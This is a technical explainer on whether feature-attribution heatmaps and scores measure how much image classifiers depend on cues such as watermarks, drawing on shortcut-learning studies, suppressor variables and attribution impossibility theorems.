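# Do attribution scores show how strongly a model depends on a cue?

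## Attribution scores and ways to measure dependence on a cue

Attribution methods are techniques for explaining what a trained machine-learning model does with a single input. If a classifier labels a photograph "horse", an attribution method gives each pixel or patch a number, its attribution score, for its part in that output. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the photograph. A cue is any identifiable part or property of the input that a model may use, such as a watermark, a background or a word. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but that the task's designers did not intend the model to use. Developers use heatmaps to look for shortcuts.

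A bright patch over a watermark in a heatmap suggests that the model uses the watermark, but a brighter patch does not necessarily mean that the decision depends more on it. Dependence (many papers say "reliance") is how much the model's output changes when someone changes the cue and leaves the rest of the input alone. An attribution score comes from a formula, and it is a separate question whether, and how closely, the score tracks dependence. The case that made heatmaps famous for detecting shortcuts shows why.

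### The horse classifier

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs labeled with twenty kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses local image texture into a long vector and applies a linear decision rule to it. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a far larger image collection. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 80.45 percent for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60 percent for the network.

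In the heatmaps, the network's high scores lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay on a photographer's copyright watermark in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse images have this kind of watermark, but nobody working with the benchmark had noticed for almost a decade. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the watermark out of a horse image, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output was virtually unchanged. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

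The heatmap led the researchers to the watermark in the corner, but the evidence that the classifier depended on it came from the edits, which settle the question for only a handful of images. Four fifths of the horse images have no watermark, and on many of those the classifier relied on hurdles and other features of show jumping. The watermark therefore cannot account for most of the classifier's performance on horses, however strongly the heatmap highlights it in the images that have one. The claim that the model uses the watermark is well supported, but nobody measured how much the model depends on it.

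### How the scores arise

The simplest score is a gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear model, in which the score for class $c$ on image $I$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$ and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights

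$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

A pixel's score is the absolute value of its weight or, in a colour image, the largest absolute value across the three channels. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank pixels by their influence on the class score, so researchers have aimed from the beginning to order parts of the input, not just find them. However, the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but removing a watermark changes many pixels by a large amount at once.

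The two can come apart completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Yet the function goes flat at $x = 1$, and the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, for images usually a black picture, to the actual input $x$:

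$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, this gives $x$ the correct score of 1. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works near the end of the network instead of at the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid that records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$ for that map, and then combines the maps:

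$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The outer ReLU discards negative values, which are evidence against the class. In the standard networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, and software enlarges it to the size of the photograph. A small watermark may therefore share a cell with whatever is next to it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is the method behind the horse heatmaps. It starts with the model's output and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. If $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributed to the activation of neuron $j$ in the next layer, then neuron $i$ receives

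$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_i z_{ij}}\,R_j ,$$

a share of each $R_j$ in proportion to its contribution. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the pixel scores add up to the output $f(x)$. This throws some light on the watermark edit. After the removal, the high scores in the corner vanished and the rest of the heatmap stayed as it was; since the scores total the output, the relevance that vanished must roughly match the drop in the output. On that one picture, then, LRP behaved much as a measure of dependence should. A comparison between the two classifiers is harder. LRP comes in several variants, which treat positive and negative contributions differently, and Lapuschkin and colleagues had to use different variants for the Fisher vector classifier and for the network. The contrast between a bright corner and a dark one survives that. A numerical comparison of the two corners would not.

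Another family of methods changes the input and records what happens to the output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 of these methods in terms of three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise the feature's influence. For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, replaces random selections of patches with a default value, and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, using its coefficients as the scores. SHAP fills in removed features with values drawn from data and summarises each feature's influence with the Shapley value, from game theory. This value is the average change in output when the feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

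The last choice, how to summarise, matters because reasonable methods can give different scores even for a simple function with no hidden parts. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to $x_1$, while the Shapley value attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". A removal test would give a third result, a score of 1 for each input, because setting either one back to zero reduces the output to zero.

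Occlusion is the most direct method in this family. One covers part of the image and looks at the output, as Zeiler and Fergus did in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use random masks in place of a single patch. They define the score of pixel $\lambda$ as the average output over all masks $M$ that leave it visible,

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M)\mid M(\lambda) = 1\big],$$

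where $I \odot M$ is the masked image. A pixel that makes no difference at all to the model therefore scores the average output over masked images, and that is usually well above zero.

An occlusion score can itself be a measurement of dependence. If a grey patch covers exactly the watermark, the drop in output measures the model's dependence on the watermark for that particular change. This leaves open whether a grey patch is the right change to make.

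### From pixel scores to a score for the cue

A watermark covers many pixels, so an experimenter has to boil their scores down to one number. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, use what can be called the attribution share: the absolute scores inside a region $F$, divided by the total over the whole input,

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}.$$

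A region's share of the total score grows with its size, and a region that covers the whole image has a share of 1 whatever the model does. The mean score per pixel avoids this. Lapuschkin and colleagues divide the average score on an object by the average over the frame. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), which retested the watermark case under controlled conditions, calculates a similar ratio for the watermarked area. A ratio of 1 means that the region's pixels score no higher on average than those in the whole image. Dividing a region's share of the score by its share of the area gives the same ratio, so a watermark with 15 percent of the total score on 5 percent of the area has a ratio of 3.

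Both numbers are relative, but a model's dependence on a cue is not. Suppose the watermark's scores add up to 2 and the rest of the image's to 8, so the watermark's share is 0.2. If retraining halves the scores everywhere else, the share rises to one third, even though the watermark's own scores haven't changed. Raw totals have the opposite problem, because they vary with the size of the network's output. Under LRP, scores sum to the output, so a network that produces larger outputs also produces larger scores overall. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided by the frame average for this reason.

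Methods whose scores have no natural zero pose another problem. RISE, for example, gives a region that covers a tenth of the image about a tenth of the total score even if the model ignores that region. A region of the same size that the model does use may score only slightly higher, because the constant part of the score is much larger than the rest.

The result of an evaluation also depends on which region of the image it counts as the cue. Zhou and colleagues point out that a missing cue can be evidence. If positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom, a model may classify an image as negative because its top edge has no watermark. High scores on the empty top edge are then correct, but an evaluation that counts only the pixels where a watermark is visible would treat them as errors.

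### Present, informative, used, and used to a degree

Four kinds of claim about a watermark are easy to confuse. The first, that it is present in the picture, is about the image. The second, that it is informative, is about the dataset and means that the watermark goes with one label more than with another. Only the third and fourth, that the model uses the watermark and how much it uses it, are about the model.

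The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) distinguishes correlations in the data from a model's use of them. It calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, and uses "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. When "shortcut" is used more loosely to mean the cue itself, one always has to add whether the model relies on it.

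A cue can be present without being informative or familiar to the model, as when a classifier trained on clean photographs is tested on photographs with a watermark. A cue can also be useful without being informative. Suppose a translucent watermark appears on half of the cat pictures and half of the dog pictures. The watermark doesn't predict the class, but it distorts pixels that matter where it overlaps the animal's fur. A model that can detect the watermark against the plain background next to the animal can correct for this distortion. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, since it carries no information about the label but helps by cancelling noise in another feature. Changing the part of the watermark over the background may well change the model's output. So when a watermark is bright in an attribution map, Clark and colleagues treat suppression as a rival to the explanation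 that the watermark predicts the class.

A cue can also be informative but unused, so cue strength cannot stand in for dependence. Cue strength is how well the cue predicts the label in the training data. Experimenters like it because they can set it exactly, for example to 60 percent agreement in one dataset and 90 percent in another. But a model can ignore a predictive cue if other features also predict the label. Zhou and colleagues describe X-ray images in which a timestamp is correlated with cancer; a model might use the timestamp, or it might use the medical signs, as doctors do. They also retested an existing dataset of dogs and birds whose backgrounds predict the label perfectly. A model trained on these images was highly accurate on the background alone and equally accurate on the animal alone, though earlier researchers had assumed that a correct heatmap must lie entirely on the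 background.

In *HullProbe*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) planted colour cues in photographs of cars and trained ordinary classifiers on the results. A tint on all painted parts agreed with the label in 95 percent of the training images, a tinted background in 90 percent, and a small corner watermark in 85 percent. When they switched the colour, the prediction changed on 82, 30 and 5 percent of the images respectively. The cues rank in the same order on both measures, but the rates of changed predictions are much further apart than the rates of agreement. The cues also differed in size and opacity, which very likely explains much of this difference. In general, how often a cue agrees with the label is not enough to show how much a model depends on it, because what a model picks up also depends on how easy the cue is to learn and on what else is available.

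Zhou and colleagues construct a dataset on which a model must use a watermark to score well. They first randomize the labels of a two-class dataset, keeping each original label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise, and then add a watermark that matches the new labels. A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, so one that does better must be using it. At $r = 0.5$, only the watermark predicts the labels, so near-perfect accuracy means near-total dependence on it. For other values of $r$, accuracy above the bound proves that the model uses the watermark, but the degree of dependence must be measured another way.

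### Yardsticks for dependence

One way to measure dependence on a cue is to remove it from the test images and record the drop in accuracy. The result is in units that people care about, but it is an average over the test set. Images that go from right to wrong are offset by images that go from wrong to right, and a cue that occurs on a fifth of the images can affect at most a fifth of them, even if the model depends on it completely there. The measure can also miss redundant cues. If a model answers "horse" when it finds a watermark *or* a hurdle, and a picture has both, removing only one doesn't change the answer. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to a common test of heatmaps, which deletes features in order of their scores and tracks how the prediction changes.

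Removing a cue cleanly is difficult. Petsiuk and colleagues note that any replacement can introduce evidence of its own. For example, a classifier may report a balloon when an oval region is revealed on a plain canvas. Blurring a small region may not remove the cue, because a good classifier can often reconstruct what was there. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the output may fall only because the edited picture is unlike anything the network was trained on. Retraining the model on data without the cue avoids this problem, but it tests whether a new model needs the cue rather than whether the original does. If the original used only feature $x_1$, the retrained model may reach the same accuracy with $x_2$, which would wrongly suggest that the original did not need $x_1$.

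The flip rate is the fraction of inputs whose predicted class changes when the cue changes. It counts every change, whatever its direction, so gains and losses cannot cancel. But it misses shifts in probability that leave the predicted class the same. In a two-class problem, it ignores a fall in the probability of "horse" from 0.95 to 0.55 but counts a fall from 0.51 to 0.49. Researchers also tend to compute the rate on images that the model originally got right, so two models may be tested on different sets of images. The edit itself can also cause flips. In their main experiment, Mohammad and Younis replaced parts of ships in photographs with the same parts of other ships, and as a control they repeated each swap with a part from a ship of the same type. The average effect of a swap was 0.18 before subtracting the control and 0.06 after, so about two thirds of the apparent dependence on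 a part's type came from ordinary variation in appearance and from the cutting and pasting.

A flip shows that the cue can overturn a decision, but not that it can produce one. In the ship experiment, the hull accounted for 46 percent of the classifier's corrected sensitivity. Yet when Mohammad and Younis gave 476 ships the hull of another type, the classifier switched to the hull's type in only 4.8 percent of cases and kept the superstructure's type in 73 percent. They therefore distinguish sensitivity from sufficiency. In the horse case, cutting out the watermark tested sensitivity, and pasting it onto the sports car tested sufficiency. A heatmap offers no obvious way to tell the two apart.

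Recording the change in the predicted probability avoids the threshold. It also works for images that the model gets wrong, and Mohammad and Younis used it on a fixed set of 104 ships to check that their results did not depend on which images each model had classified correctly. However, near 0 and 1, large changes in the underlying class score barely move the probability, so a very confident model can look less dependent than a less confident one that uses the cue in the same way. The probability can also rise because the scores of competing classes fell, which is why Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw class score.

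Worst-group accuracy requires no editing. Evaluators sort the test images into groups by label and cue, then report accuracy on the group where the model does worst, usually one where the shortcut points to the wrong label. They need to know the cue's value for every image, and the result is only indirect evidence of dependence. Mohammad and Younis object that a model may improve on the hard group through better calibration or by memorising examples, while still relying on the cue as much as before. In their own tests with planted colour cues, however, worst-group accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.97 over 35 configurations. Planted cues on a balanced test set are the most favourable setting for such agreement, because the groups differ in little except the cue. In natural data, the hard group may be hard for several reasons at once.

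Another measure is the accuracy gap between test data with the cue and test data where the cue is absent or no longer linked to the label. Clark and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures in which 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a watermark. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat picture. It was 0.92 on test pictures with the same imbalance, 0.86 on pictures with no watermarks, and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. A classifier trained with watermarks equally common on both animals scored about 0.89 on all three test sets. In these two cases, the gap reflects whether the classifier relied on the watermark. But a gap of 0.05 also appeared without any such shortcut. A classifier that had never seen a watermark in training scored 0.90 on pictures without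 watermarks and 0.85 on the imbalanced ones. It cannot have learned that watermarks mean "dog", so the unfamiliar pattern must have disturbed it in some other way.

Each of these measures uses a particular change to the cue, set of images and way of counting, so none of them alone defines a model's dependence on the cue. When a study reports that attribution scores agree or disagree with dependence, the measure it used matters a good deal. Agreement with two quite different measures is stronger evidence than a tight correlation with one.

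### Detection, ranking and graded tracking

The claim that attribution scores reveal dependence has three versions of different strength. Detection means that the score is high when the model uses the cue and low when it does not. Ranking means that cues, or models, with greater dependence get higher scores. Graded tracking means that the score changes with the degree of dependence. If $D$ is a model's dependence on the cue and $A$ is the score, then $A \approx g(D)$ for a single increasing function $g$ across all the models under comparison, and $g$ must be steep enough that differences in $D$ change $A$ by more than the noise.

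The horse case is evidence for detection, because the watermark scored high for the classifier whose answer changed with it and low for the one whose answer did not. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one cue and two models that had very different designs and were trained on different editions of the benchmark. Elsewhere in the same paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues rely on something closer to graded tracking. They followed networks through 200 stages of learning the video game Breakout, and took the rising mean score on the tunnels at the sides of the brick wall as a sign that the networks were shifting to a strategy of digging through. The curves agree across six training runs and fit the way the networks came to play. But the researchers did not intervene on the tunnels to compare the effect with the curves, and gradient scores for the same networks put no weight on the tunnels.

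Suppose that changing a watermark flips a classifier's prediction on 39 of 100 test images. Engineers then retrain its last layer on data in which the watermark no longer predicts the label, and the same change now flips 12 of 100. (These figures come from Mohammad and Younis, for a colour cue on ships' hulls; worst-group accuracy also rose from 0.37 to 0.73.) With 100 images per measurement, the standard error of the difference is about six percentage points. The 27-point fall is therefore much larger than sampling error, but a fall from 39 to 35 would be too small to detect, so it would be unfair to fault an attribution score for missing it.

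The score on the watermark detects the dependence only if it is higher than it would be for a classifier that ignores the watermark. This must hold both before and after retraining, because the dependence is still 12 after retraining. Checking this requires a reference value from a model known to ignore the cue, computed on the same images. Without one, a bright patch may reflect only salience, which is how much a structure stands out in the picture because of its brightness or sharp edges. If the reference were an attribution share of 0.10, give or take 0.01, shares of 0.20 before retraining and 0.15 after it would both count as detection.

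They would also rank the two classifiers correctly. Values of 0.151 and 0.150 would too, if the difference held up over repeated training runs, but an engineer who had only one of the classifiers could not use that difference.

Tracking is a stricter requirement. The flip rate fell by 69 percent, so for the share to fall in proportion, its excess over the reference would have to shrink from 0.10 to about 0.03, giving a share of 0.13 after retraining. At 0.15, the excess would only have halved, and anyone who judged the retraining by the heatmap would underestimate its effect. Some other curve might still relate the scores to the flip rates, but two classifiers can't establish it, because an increasing curve can be drawn through any two points in the right order. Establishing it would take a series of models with intermediate flip rates, and then another model to test whether the curve predicts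 its flip rate. With the real ships, Grad-CAM's share on the hull went from 0.34 to 0.31.

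## What the mathematics of the scores implies

In a linear model, attribution scores track dependence exactly. Let the output be $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$. The gradient is the same everywhere, so Integrated Gradients has nothing to average out and gives feature $i$ the score

$$w_i\,(x_i - x'_i),$$

the weight times the distance from the baseline. The Shapley value agrees, because adding feature $i$ changes the output by this amount wherever it comes in the order. If removed features take random values from a dataset, the dataset average $\mu_i$ becomes the baseline, and the score is $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, note. An experimenter who simply resets the feature to its baseline and records the drop in output gets the same number again. Doubling the weight doubles both the score and the effect.

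Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that this agreement follows from three properties: the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ (completeness), a feature that never affects the output scores zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores (linearity). On a linear model, only $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ satisfies all three. On a smooth curved model, any method with these properties gives the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder of at most $LdM/2$, where $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, $d$ is the number of features, and $L$ measures how sensitive the method is to changes in the model. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is about 150,000. Even with $L = 1$, the curvature would have to stay below roughly 0.00001 to keep the remainder under 1, so the bound guarantees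 little for an image network.

Even in a linear model, an attribution score can misrepresent how strongly the model depends on a cue, because the score also depends on the cue's distance from the baseline. Suppose a cue is 1 on images with a watermark and 0 on the rest, has weight $w$, and occurs in a fraction $p$ of the reference data. If the baseline is the dataset average, the cue scores $w(1-p)$ on a watermarked image. For a weight of 1, the score is 0.8 if a fifth of the reference images have the watermark and 0.1 if nine tenths do, although removing the watermark lowers the output by 1 in both cases. A model with a weight of 2 scores only 0.2 when nine tenths of the reference images have the watermark, so it ranks below a model that has half the weight but scores 0.8 because the watermark is rarer in its reference data.

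The rest of the effect appears on images without the watermark, where the cue scores $-wp$. The gap between the two scores is exactly $w$, so comparing the same picture with and without the watermark recovers the dependence, but a single heatmap does not. Averaging absolute scores over the dataset doesn't recover it either, because the average is $2wp(1-p)$, which also depends on $p$ and peaks when half the images have the watermark. An experimenter who adds watermarks to more images and also uses those images as the reference will therefore see the scores change even if the model stays the same. A fixed black baseline avoids this, but a black watermark then scores zero whatever its weight, because it matches the baseline.

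### What normalising removes

Dividing by the total creates a different problem, because a cue's share can stay the same when the model comes to depend on it more. Suppose an image has a cue and some content, each coded as 1 against a baseline of 0. The model gives the cue a weight of 1 and the content a weight of 2, so the cue's attribution share is one third. After more training, the weights are 2 and 4. Removing the cue now lowers the output by 2 instead of 1, but the share is still one third.

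Whether the share should have changed depends on how dependence is measured. If the sign of the output decides the class and there is no constant term, doubling every weight never changes a decision, so the flip rate stays the same and the constant share is right. In probabilities, dependence falls. With a logistic output, removing the cue lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.881 before the extra training and from 0.998 to 0.982 after it, so the drop shrinks from about seven percentage points to less than two. The same change in the model doubles its dependence on the cue when measured by the raw output, leaves it unchanged when measured by the flip rate, and cuts it by more than three quarters when measured by probability. No single score can match all three.

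### Two cues that do the same work

Suppose either of two cues, $a$ and $b$, is enough to produce the full output:

$$f(a,b) = \min(1,\, a+b), \qquad a = b = 1,$$

with a baseline of zero for both. This is the saturating function from the discussion of gradients, with its input split between two cues. The table sets it beside a model that averages the cues.

| Quantity for cue $a$ | $\min(1, a+b)$ | $(a+b)/2$ |
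|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1/2 |
| Drop when $a$ alone goes | 0 | 1/2 |
| Rise when $a$ alone joins the baseline | 1 | 1/2 |
| Drop when $a$ and $b$ both go | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For the first model, the gradient of zero correctly describes the effect of tiny changes. The zero from single removal is the correct effect of deleting a watermark from a picture that also has a hurdle, if the model accepts either. The 1 in the third row correctly indicates sufficiency. The Shapley value of one half is the average of two effects, 0 when $b$ is already there and 1 when it isn't. It makes sense as a way of dividing credit for what the cues do together, but no edit to this picture has an effect of one half.

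The Shapley value does not measure how much the output would change without the watermark, though, and no rescaling can fix this. Both models get scores of one half and one half, but deleting $a$ changes nothing in one model and halves the output of the other. Any rule that converts these scores into a removal effect gives the same answer for both models, so it must be wrong about at least one.

Overlap between features has a similar effect on scores that measure how well the features predict the label rather than how one model behaves. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, compare two sources of data. In the first, the features are independent and $Y = X_1 + X_2$. In the second, the features have a correlation of 0.5 and $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \sqrt{6}\,X_1X_2$. In both cases, each feature alone explains half the variance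 of $Y$, and the two together explain all of it. This is because the interaction in the second source adds exactly as much predictive power as the overlap removes. Any score computed from these figures, including a Shapley value, is therefore the same for both sources.

When two cues nearly always occur together, a model may also learn to depend on either one. One training run might put all the weight on the watermark and the next all of it on the hurdle, with the same accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete under these conditions. If two equally good models depend on the cues in opposite orders, a ranking that is faithful to each must reverse between them, so it isn't stable. A ranking can still be correct for one trained model, but a developer who retrains the model can't assume that the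 old ranking still holds.

### A cue that says nothing about the label

The suppressor raises a harder question, because here people disagree about what the right score would be. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, begin with a label $z$ that is either $-1$ or $1$. One feature is the label plus noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the other is the noise alone, $x_2 = \eta$. Nobody could guess the label from $x_2$ better than chance. Yet the best model uses it, because subtracting the noise recovers the label perfectly:

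$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z.$$

If $z = 1$ and $\eta = 0.7$, the features are 1.7 and 0.7. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give them scores of 1.7 and $-0.7$, so the suppressor $x_2$ has an attribution share of 29 percent. The model depends on $x_2$, because setting it to 2 and leaving $x_1$ unchanged lowers the output from 1 to $-0.3$ and flips the predicted class.

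Wilming and colleagues also solve the case where the two features share their noise only in part. If the noise in them has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best linear weights stand in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

With the variances used in the paper's illustrations, 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.703 and $-0.711$. The feature with no information about the label gets the larger weight in absolute value.

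Tests based on removal also give the suppressor, $x_2$, a nonzero score. By Wilming and colleagues' formulas, deleting $x_2$ from this model raises the mean squared error by 0.25, compared with 1.02 for $x_1$. Shuffling $x_2$ across examples raises it by 0.51, compared with 1.91 for $x_1$. The informative feature, $x_1$, scores much higher even though the weights are almost equal, because these tests measure lost accuracy and not just change in the output.

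The dependence vanishes if the noise $\eta$ is changed at its source instead. When it goes from 0.7 to 2, $x_1$ becomes 3 and $x_2$ becomes 2, so the output is still 1. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) make this point about an equivalent example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, and take it as a reason to doubt that the phrase "using a feature" has a clear meaning. The same two interventions are possible with the translucent watermark on the cat and dog pictures. Adding the whole watermark corresponds to changing $\eta$, and editing only the part over the background corresponds to changing $x_2$ alone. If a model cancels the watermark perfectly, the background part can have a high score even though adding or removing the whole watermark never flips a prediction.

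### Is the suppressor's score an error?

Haufe and colleagues think that it is, at least for most of the purposes people have in mind. They hold methods to the statistical association property: if a method marks a feature as important, the feature must be statistically associated with the label,

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y,$$

where $e_j$ is the score and the crossed-out symbol means "is not independent of". Gradients, LRP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the usual forms of SHAP all lack this property. The requirement goes back to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which distinguished importance as influence on the model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to the target, and opted for the latter. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) builds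 the verdict into its title.

They argue that readers can misinterpret a high score. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age. A doctor who sees the high score for age may wrongly conclude that age predicts the disease. Or suppose a hiring model has a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting the attribute or subtracting its influence from the other inputs. Deleting the attribute would be sensible in the first case but could make matters worse in the second.

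The main reply, from Chen and colleagues, is that a score can be "true to the model" or "true to the data" and that the user has to choose. They compare two versions of the Shapley value. The interventional version breaks the correlations between features when it fills in missing values, while the observational version keeps them. They trained a linear model on mortality data from 25,535 people without using body mass index, so the model did not depend on it at all. The interventional version gave body mass index a score of zero. The observational version gave it a score above zero because it is correlated with features that the model does use.

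They also trained a model of loan defaults and reset each applicant's features to the average, in order of the features' scores. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional order than with the observational one. The observational scores were better for finding the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated drug response. Neither version is better in general, but the loan test is the relevant one for dependence, and the interventional scores did better on it. Choosing between the versions does not settle the dispute over suppressors, since both can give a suppressor a nonzero score.

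Scores that satisfy the statistical association property don't reliably show whether a model depends on a feature. Haufe and colleagues recommend a method called Pattern, which for a linear model scores each feature by its covariance with the output. It gives the suppressor a score of zero, as they intend. But if a third feature is an exact copy of the label and the model ignores it, Pattern still gives that feature a high score, because the copy covaries with the output. A model can also depend on features that are useless individually. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two coin flips comes up heads (the XOR function). Neither coin alone is associated with the label, but changing either one always changes the correct answer.

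Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that judging features one at a time is not enough. (Their example, a product of two independent 0/1 variables, doesn't quite work, because each factor is correlated with the product. With values of $-1$ and $1$ it becomes XOR and does.) Their remedy is a Shapley value that takes the causes of the data into account. They illustrate it with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test, so that blood glucose is

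$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, $Y$ is 1 for a diabetic, and $U$ is noise. The ordinary Shapley value makes carbohydrates look protective, because a large breakfast explains a high reading without diabetes. The new version sets glucose by intervention instead of conditioning on it, and breakfast then gets no importance.

That answer is right about diabetes but wrong about a model that predicts diabetes from $G$ and $C$. The formula predicts a reading of 149 both for a diabetic after 60 grams of carbohydrate and for a healthy patient after 160 grams, so any good model has to change its prediction when $C$ changes. An engineer would want to know about this kind of dependence, because if the noise in $x_1$ and $x_2$ became independent after deployment, with the same variance in each, subtracting $x_2$ would double the variance of the noise in the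 output instead of removing the noise. A high score for $x_2$ correctly shows that the model uses $x_2$. The mistake Haufe and colleagues warn about is taking that score to mean that $x_2$ predicts the label.

### The impossibility theorems

In the redundancy example, two models had the same scores but behaved differently. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that this problem is general for methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, if the class of models that the user considers possible is moderately rich. Roughly, the class must contain models that agree near the input in question and differ elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not.

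Suppose a user wants to know whether a feature is spurious in the sense that changing it, within some neighbourhood of the input, leaves the output alone. The user may apply any rule whatever to the scores. Let $s$ be the rate at which the rule catches features that matter and $t$ the rate at which it clears features that don't, each in the worst case over the class of models. Then

$$s + t \le 1.$$

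In the worst case, using the scores for this test is no better than tossing a coin or always answering "it matters", both of which achieve a total of 1.

Two models can give a cue the same score but respond differently to small changes in it. Suppose a model has a single cue $u$, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Completeness requires the cue's score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. The score is therefore 1 both for $f(u) = u$ and for a model that rises from 0 to 1 by $u = 0.5$ and then stays flat, but near $u = 1$ the second model's output doesn't respond to the cue at all. A third model rises to 1 at $u = 0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $u = 1$. Its score is 0, although near $u = 1$ its output responds to small changes twice as strongly as that of $f(u) = u$. Linearity extends this result to models with many features, because adding a function that is zero near the input and nonzero towards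 the baseline shifts the scores by that function's own scores without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

In the one-cue example, the score is exactly right about replacing the cue with its baseline and wrong only about smaller changes. With two cues, the score can be wrong even about full replacement, as the redundancy table shows. The theorem applies only to complete methods, so it does not cover the plain gradient, Grad-CAM or RISE. The plain gradient is reliable by definition for tiny changes, but the theorem leaves open whether Grad-CAM and RISE are reliable. The theorem also describes the worst case over all possible networks, including ones that no training run would produce, so it does not give the error rate for ordinary classifiers. It does show that a method can satisfy the axioms and still fail to reveal dependence.

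*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that failure on highly complex models is hardly surprising. It proves that feature-by-feature attribution already fails for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, which it presents as the bleaker finding. It proposes scoring the whole group instead. In the redundancy example, the pair $\{a, b\}$ gets a score of 1, which matches the drop in output when both are deleted. However, the group score cannot separate the effect of the watermark from that of the hurdle.

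### Restricting the class of models

If the trouble comes from a rich class of models, knowing more about the model should help. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out how much we need to know. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs that the model's output at the explained input doesn't already rule out. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even with a limit on how steep the function can be. They are also uninformative for functions that stay very close to a straight line, because a tiny wiggle can have any slope. Gradients become informative once there is also a limit on how fast they can change.

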